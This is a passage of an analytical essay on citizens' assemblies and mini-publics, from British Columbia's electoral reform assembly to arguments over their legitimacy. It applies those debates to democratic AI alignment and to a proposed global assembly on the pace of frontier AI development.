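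According to Warren and Gastil, the organizers used a near-random process to choose one woman and one man from each district, and excluded politicians and party professionals. The assembly worked for ten months. Members spent the first three learning about electoral systems from lectures, small-group discussions and advocates. They then returned to their districts for three months of public hearings and submissions. In the final deliberation phase, they ranked the values that an electoral system should serve, such as fairness and proportionality, and looked for the system that served them best. They met for two days every other weekend during the learning and deliberation phases, about two dozen days in all.

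The assembly chose the single transferable vote (STV), in which each district has several seats and voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a fixed quota wins a seat. Votes beyond the quota pass to those voters' next choices, as do votes for eliminated candidates. The members preferred STV to a mixed system with party lists by 123 votes to 31, and then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the public. The final vote was nearly unanimous even though the members had split four to one over which reform was best. Most of those who had wanted the mixed system evidently preferred STV to no change, or did not want the assembly to end in disagreement.

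In May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60 per cent the legislature required. The province held a second referendum on STV in May 2009, and support fell to 39 per cent.

### Why people voted for it

The overwhelming majority of voters in 2005 knew little about the proposed STV system, according to a survey by the political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues that Warren and Gastil draw on. Many of these voters seem to have asked who was proposing it instead of voting no. About three-fifths of voters, whom Cutler and colleagues called "distrustful populists", wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves who had the public interest in mind. A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to be satisfied on these points, and those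 who were satisfied were more likely to vote yes.

Most supporters apparently trusted the assembly's members rather than weighing their reasons. It is less clear whether knowing about the assembly caused anyone to vote yes, because people who already disliked the old electoral system had more reason to read about a body that might replace it.

Warren and Gastil find further support in the 2009 result. By then the public had largely forgotten the assembly, so voters could no longer rely on its members. But the lopsided election of 2001 was also eight years in the past, and the province had since given public money to organized campaigns on both sides. The fall of nearly 19 points is what one would expect if trust in the assembly had won many of the votes in 2005, but these other changes could account for some of it.

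Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state legislature created in 2009 to help voters judge ballot measures, provides a cleaner test. In the original format, 24 voters spend five days studying a measure and write a one-page statement, which the state sends to every registered household in the official voters' pamphlet. The statement contains the panel's main findings, arguments for and against, and its final vote. In 2010 one panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure on mandatory minimum sentences that had nearly 70 per cent support. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of people who had not seen the statement supported the measure, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read it.

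The readers had seen both the arguments and the 21–3 vote, so the experiment does not establish which of them changed people's minds. Researchers could find out by showing some voters only the arguments and others only the vote. But reading the statement made people more likely to think they needed more information, and no more certain of their position, which suggests that they were reconsidering rather than simply deferring to the panel. The measure passed anyway, so the statement evidently did not reach or persuade enough voters.

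### The counterfactual claim

Trusting a panel because its members are "people like us" makes most sense if they think what the rest of us would think after the same experience. This is the counterfactual claim, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Before the event, the sample resembles the public.
2. Good conditions change the sample's opinions in a certain way.
3. The same conditions would therefore change the public's opinions in the same way.

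For the argument to work, the sample must resemble the public not only in age, sex and initial opinion but also in how its members react to information and discussion. Suppose 40 per cent of the public supports the chatbot rule, and so does 40 per cent of a panel made up of the quarter of invitees who agreed to come. After a weekend, support on the panel rises to 60 per cent. Whether an informed public would adopt the rule depends on how the people who stayed away would have reacted, which can't be judged from how representative the panel looks. If they would have reacted in the same way, the rule would pass. If they would have kept their original opinions, only 45 per cent of an informed public would support it (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40), and the rule would fail.

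Organizers could partly test this by randomly selecting some of the people who declined and offering them much more money to attend. If these reluctant participants changed their minds in the same way as the willing ones, it would be safer to assume that others would too.

The second step requires evidence, usually from a control group, that the event caused the change. It also requires good conditions. If the briefing was slanted, the panel shows what the public would think after a slanted briefing.

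Sampling error affects the whole argument, because even a perfectly random draw can produce an unusual group. If a share p of a random sample of n people supports a proposal, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 per cent support, the margin of sampling error is about 18 percentage points for a panel of 29, the number who finished in Snohomish County, and about 8 points for a panel of 160. A 60–40 result on the smaller panel therefore does not establish that a majority of the informed public would agree. British Columbia's vote of 146 to 7 is far too lopsided to be explained by chance in the selection of members.

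But the formula assumes that each member deliberated separately. In an assembly, members hear the same lecturers and each other, so one eloquent member can influence everybody. Repeated panels would show how much this matters. Suppose five panels of 160 people, drawn from the same public, considered the same rule and supported it by 35, 50, 60, 70 and 85 per cent. The average is 60 and the standard deviation is 19 points, but sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 4. Most of the variation would have to come from what happened in the panels. If all five results were close to 60, the claim would be much more credible, although five panels that used the same slanted briefing could agree and all be misleading.

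Ontario convened a similar assembly in 2006, which is the nearest thing to a repetition. Its members also rejected the existing system, but they voted 94 to 8 for a mixed system, the kind that British Columbia's assembly had turned down. Ontario's voters then rejected the mixed system by 63 per cent to 37. The two provinces have different publics, so both assemblies could have been right about their own. Still, the comparison seems to support replacing the old system more strongly than it supports STV in particular. Countries also differed on the same proposals in Meta's forums, which is another reason not to extend a verdict beyond the public from which the sample was drawn.

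The last step also depends on what "the same conditions" means for millions of people. If all of British Columbia had deliberated for ten months, parties and interest groups would have tried to influence the discussion throughout. The claim is easier to defend if it is about what each person would think after serving on a panel like this one. Most voters have not served on one, so a referendum cannot test this version of the claim, and the defeat of STV does not refute it.

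### Whether the public can call the verdict its own

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving mini-publics the power to make binding decisions without an election or referendum to ratify them. She is willing to grant that a panel can be perfectly representative, but argues that the public still could not treat the panel's decision as its own.

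Lafont describes a panel as both a mirror and a filter. It mirrors the public because ordinary people sit on it, and it filters their opinions through information and argument. But the better the filter works, the less the members' opinions resemble the public's, so deliberative democrats "simply cannot have it both ways", she writes. If a panel deserves power because it resembles the public, it loses that claim when its members change their minds. Better judgment could justify its power instead, but then a group of experts, or a panel without its most biased members, might deserve more.

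Lafont argues that the members of a panel disagree too much with each other for citizens to trust them simply as similar people who had more time, as a supporter of panels might propose. A person who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce. Someone who hears that a panel approved the chatbot rule by 60 to 40 does not know which side she would have joined, since both sides heard the same arguments. She could read the panel's materials to find out, but then she would be relying on her own judgment.

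This is less of a problem when a panel is nearly unanimous. If the counterfactual claim holds, a citizen of British Columbia who knew of nothing else that set her apart could estimate a chance of about 95 per cent that she would have voted with the assembly's final majority. When a panel is divided, organizers could help people by reporting how different kinds of members voted and why. The widower could then see what others who valued companion programs had decided.

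But Lafont's point does not depend on how reliable the prediction is. A waiter may correctly predict a regular customer's order, but the customer still hasn't ordered. For Lafont, self-government requires that citizens be able to endorse the laws that bind them for reasons they can accept, so a reliable forecast that they would endorse a law is not enough.

Defenders of binding panels think she exaggerates the gap between the members and everyone else. People who learn about a subject in a class or reading group are still ordinary citizens, and panel members soon go back to living under the rules they made. Members can also explain their decision to the public, which the political theorist Jane Mansbridge regards as a form of accountability even when voters cannot punish anyone. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, 65 per cent of members said they were not speaking only for themselves.

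These defenders also accuse Lafont of a double standard. In later work she defends judicial review, in which courts make binding decisions about people's rights, because citizens can start a public argument by bringing cases. A binding panel could start one too, and would probably attract more attention than a panel that politicians can ignore. Even when elected officials have the last word, citizens live under many decisions that nobody has justified to them.

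The comparison with courts is good, but it supports less than these defenders want. Judges must apply existing law and give written reasons, a losing party can often appeal, and legislatures can sometimes change the law afterwards. A panel with similar limits would be easier to accept than one with general power to legislate. Surveys also find little support for binding panels, but there have been hardly any, so the public's reaction to them remains uncertain.

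Lafont would keep mini-publics, and thinks they are most useful when the panel's conclusion differs from majority opinion. A minority can then point to a representative group that came to share its view after hearing both sides, and ask the majority to reconsider. Oregon's statement on sentencing worked in roughly this way, although the majority was not persuaded. Lafont accepts that persuading the majority takes longer. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposes letting a commission oversee sentencing, so that politicians cannot exploit public anger after a terrible crime. Lafont replies that settled public opinion protects people better, and points to Europe, where she thinks no amount of manipulation would bring back the death penalty.

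### When trust is reasonable

Warren and Gastil argue that citizens can trust a panel without giving up their own judgment, because trusting someone means judging that she is competent and that her interests agree with yours. A citizen who makes this judgment well can spend her limited time on questions where nobody deserves her trust. Certificates and codes of conduct help people decide whether to trust doctors and auditors, but in party politics the people who know most are usually those with the strongest reasons to mislead.

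Warren and Gastil think mini-publics can fill this gap, because lottery selection brings in fewer partisans and the learning phase makes the members competent. Outsiders could also check on British Columbia's assembly, because it met in public and put its materials online. It could only propose a ballot question, so it needed to keep its credibility with voters.

Lafont's disagreement with Warren and Gastil depends mainly on whether the members' interests match those of the person asked to trust them. Electoral reform was a favourable case because politicians had a great deal at stake, while most citizens had no personal interest in one way of counting votes over another. The widower's interest in the chatbot rule differs from that of most panel members. He may be sure they were honest, competent and well informed, and still have no reason to think they chose what he would have.

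Even when trust is reasonable, it gives people a different kind of reason from the panel's. An assembly member might have supported STV because it made seats more proportional to votes, while a voter who trusted her supported it because she did. If the assembly's argument contained a mistake, the voter could not have noticed, and thousands of people who relied on the same assembly would have repeated it. Their votes would add no evidence that STV was the better system.

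### Public justification without public deliberation

Lafont assumes that citizens must take part in justifying the rules they live under. Kevin Vallier, who defended moderate idealization, denies this. In "Public Justification Versus Public Deliberation" (2015), he argues that philosophers have wrongly tied public justification to public deliberation. Public justification concerns whether each person has sufficient reason to accept a rule, and how well people deliberate doesn't affect whether those reasons exist.

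A rule against poisoning wells could be justified to everyone in a village that had never discussed it. A village might also discuss a new tax for a month and adopt it by a large majority, even though some families had no good reason to accept it. Vallier therefore puts the main burden on officials, because their choices have a real effect on the law. They should propose only what each member of the public has sufficient reason to accept, while citizens can argue however they like.

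If Vallier is right, a panel's verdict is at best evidence of what suitably idealized citizens have reason to accept, and does not justify anything by itself. Panels then don't have to meet the impossible demand that a hundred people deliberate on behalf of millions. This view also answers part of Lafont's objection, because the widower's reasons for or against the rule do not depend on whether he took part.

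Public justification is owed to each person, so a majority matters much less, and the members who voted no may provide the most useful evidence. An official who wanted to know whether STV was justified to everyone in British Columbia should have asked the seven dissenters for their reasons. Their votes mattered little if they had misunderstood how STV counts votes, but a reasonable objection that nobody could answer would still stand despite the 146 votes in favor.

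Even a unanimous panel can miss such an objection. If one person in a hundred has a decisive reason to reject the chatbot rule, a random panel of 160 has about a 20 per cent chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁶⁰). If one person in a thousand does, the chance is about 85 per cent. Officials who want to find these objections would do better to look for people with unusual experience of chatbots than to convene a larger random sample.

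Vallier's view is hard to apply in practice because it is difficult to discover people's reasons without asking them. An official who decides alone what the widower has sufficient reason to accept may only be attributing her own opinions to him. Someone who accepts Vallier's distinction can therefore still agree with Böker that citizens should have a continuing right to demand a justification, because people who can object will sometimes correct officials who have misjudged their reasons.

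### Who should choose principles for AI

The same arguments came up in a 2025 debate about alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as they should. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of getting a system to follow principles from the normative problem of choosing them. For example, having thousands of people rate a chatbot's answers is a way to train it, but it does not make the choice of principles democratic, since a company can still decide what the raters should reward.

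Experts in ethics or the people affected could choose the principles. If anyone knew for certain which principles were right, that knowledge would justify using them. Steingrüber and Baum think nobody knows this, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. They call this a justificatory gap, which supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say.

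One argument for doing so, based on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, is that many ordinary people may be more likely than a few experts to find the right answer. If 101 people choose between two options, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the majority has about an 84 per cent chance of being right. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, that falls to about 16 per cent. Panel members influence each other, so their judgments are not independent, and nobody knows whether their chances of being right are above or below 50 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of ethicists. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made the democratic approach attractive.

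They think a more promising argument is that experts who impose their principles on everyone may be coercing people illegitimately. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling had warned of "unjust value imposition or even domination". This argument favours democratic alignment only if an AI system's principles can coerce its users, the coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure can justify it, and an expert procedure cannot.

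The first of these conditions is doubtful for some versions of the chatbot rule. If one company's companion program interrupts the widower every evening, he can switch to another, unless a single company supplies nearly all such programs or the law requires the reminder. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against monopoly and a mix of expert judgment and public participation.

The hardest condition for a panel to meet is that a democratic procedure must justify the coercion. The argument was that people affected by the principles should have a say in them, but a panel gives a say only to its members. Everyone else had a chance of being selected, but for a national panel that chance is tiny. A company that calls its principles democratic because a panel approved them is relying on the counterfactual claim and assuming that Lafont is wrong about what that claim can establish.

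A panel could still help choose the principles. Steingrüber and Baum divide that choice into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and combining them into a decision. Citizens could identify reasons the experts overlooked, such as how a reminder affects a lonely person, and experts could add others. This doesn't require the panel's vote to represent anyone.

### Evidence, advice and authority

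Much of the disagreement about panels comes from treating three uses of a verdict as one.

| Use | What the verdict is supposed to do | What this needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Make it more likely that informed citizens would accept a rule, or that the rule is right | A suitable sample, good conditions and a full record of disagreements |
| Advice | Give people a reason to think again before they decide for themselves | Reasons that outsiders can check, and decision-makers who respond to them |
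| Authority | Settle the question for people who took no part | A mandate from those people, and a way to challenge or reverse the decision |

The government gave British Columbia's assembly authority to write the ballot question, but the assembly's recommendation was only advice to voters. Researchers can still treat that recommendation as evidence of what an informed public would have chosen, regardless of the referendum result.

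A panel's verdict can be useful for one purpose and not for another. A small panel may offer an excellent argument that nobody had considered, even if it is weak evidence of public opinion, while a large, carefully run panel may be strong evidence and still have no right to bind anyone. Lafont's objection is strongest against giving panels authority, and she welcomes panels that advise. Warren and Gastil mostly defend advice that busy people may reasonably follow without checking it, which is the kind of advice closest to authority.

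### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The distinction matters for a September 2026 proposal by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They proposed that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments, should help set the pace of the most advanced AI. With Andrew Sorota, they had already called for global, democratic AI governance in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organizers were setting up a global assembly, which would begin with climate.

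*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang 2026) appeared eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed with him. Landemore and Tang think agreement is not enough, because the companies, and the governments in Washington and Beijing, all fear that their rivals will race ahead. They compare the situation to a stag hunt. The hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but it will escape if any of them leaves to catch a hare. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a hare.

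Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each of two hunters, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits alone gets nothing. The expected value of waiting is 4 multiplied by the probability that the other hunter also waits, so waiting beats taking the hare only if that probability is above 75 per cent. A hunter who is 60 per cent sure of his partner will leave for the hare, and one who is 80 per cent sure will stay, although both want the same thing. Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification that the others have slowed down, and a witness everyone believes. They doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies, judging by thresholds the companies define, could reassure a rival government.

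An assembly's verdict would be useful evidence of how much risk an informed sample of humanity would accept, and for what benefits. But governments that cooperate to limit the risk need to know whether the others are doing their part, and public support for cooperation doesn't show that. Citizens cannot find out by deliberating whether a company is secretly training a stronger model. They could examine technical inspectors' reports and say whether they believe them, but governments would then have to trust both the inspectors and the citizens.

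American politicians would learn little new about public opinion from an assembly that advised slowing down AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has still rejected a slowdown. An assembly could answer questions that the polls leave out, such as how long a slowdown people would accept if it also delayed new medicines, and whether they would still want one if China did not take part. It might also conclude that AI should not slow down, and its organizers would have to publish that result just as prominently.

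Authority would be the hardest to obtain. In an assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population, about 170 members would live in China and about 40 in the United States. The agreement of these two countries' governments matters most, and each could say that foreigners had outvoted its citizens. Some members would also come from countries where disagreeing with the government in public is dangerous, so their votes might not show what they think.

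Landemore seems to accept this limit in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from the month before. She proposed a quick worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, then online discussions among people, and finally local and national assemblies leading to a global one. The resulting principles would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce them, but governments and campaigners could cite them, and states that ignored them would damage their reputations. The principles would be advice that may slowly gain some authority. That might take decades, as it did for the Declaration, but the decision about pace is urgent.

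Companies and governments could give an assembly more influence by committing in advance to how they will respond to its proposals. British Columbia's government agreed to hold a referendum before it knew what the members would propose. An AI company could similarly promise, before a global assembly met, to delay its next model by a stated number of months if the assembly asked for this and inspectors confirmed that the company's rivals were doing the same. The company could still break its promise, but everyone would know what it had promised.
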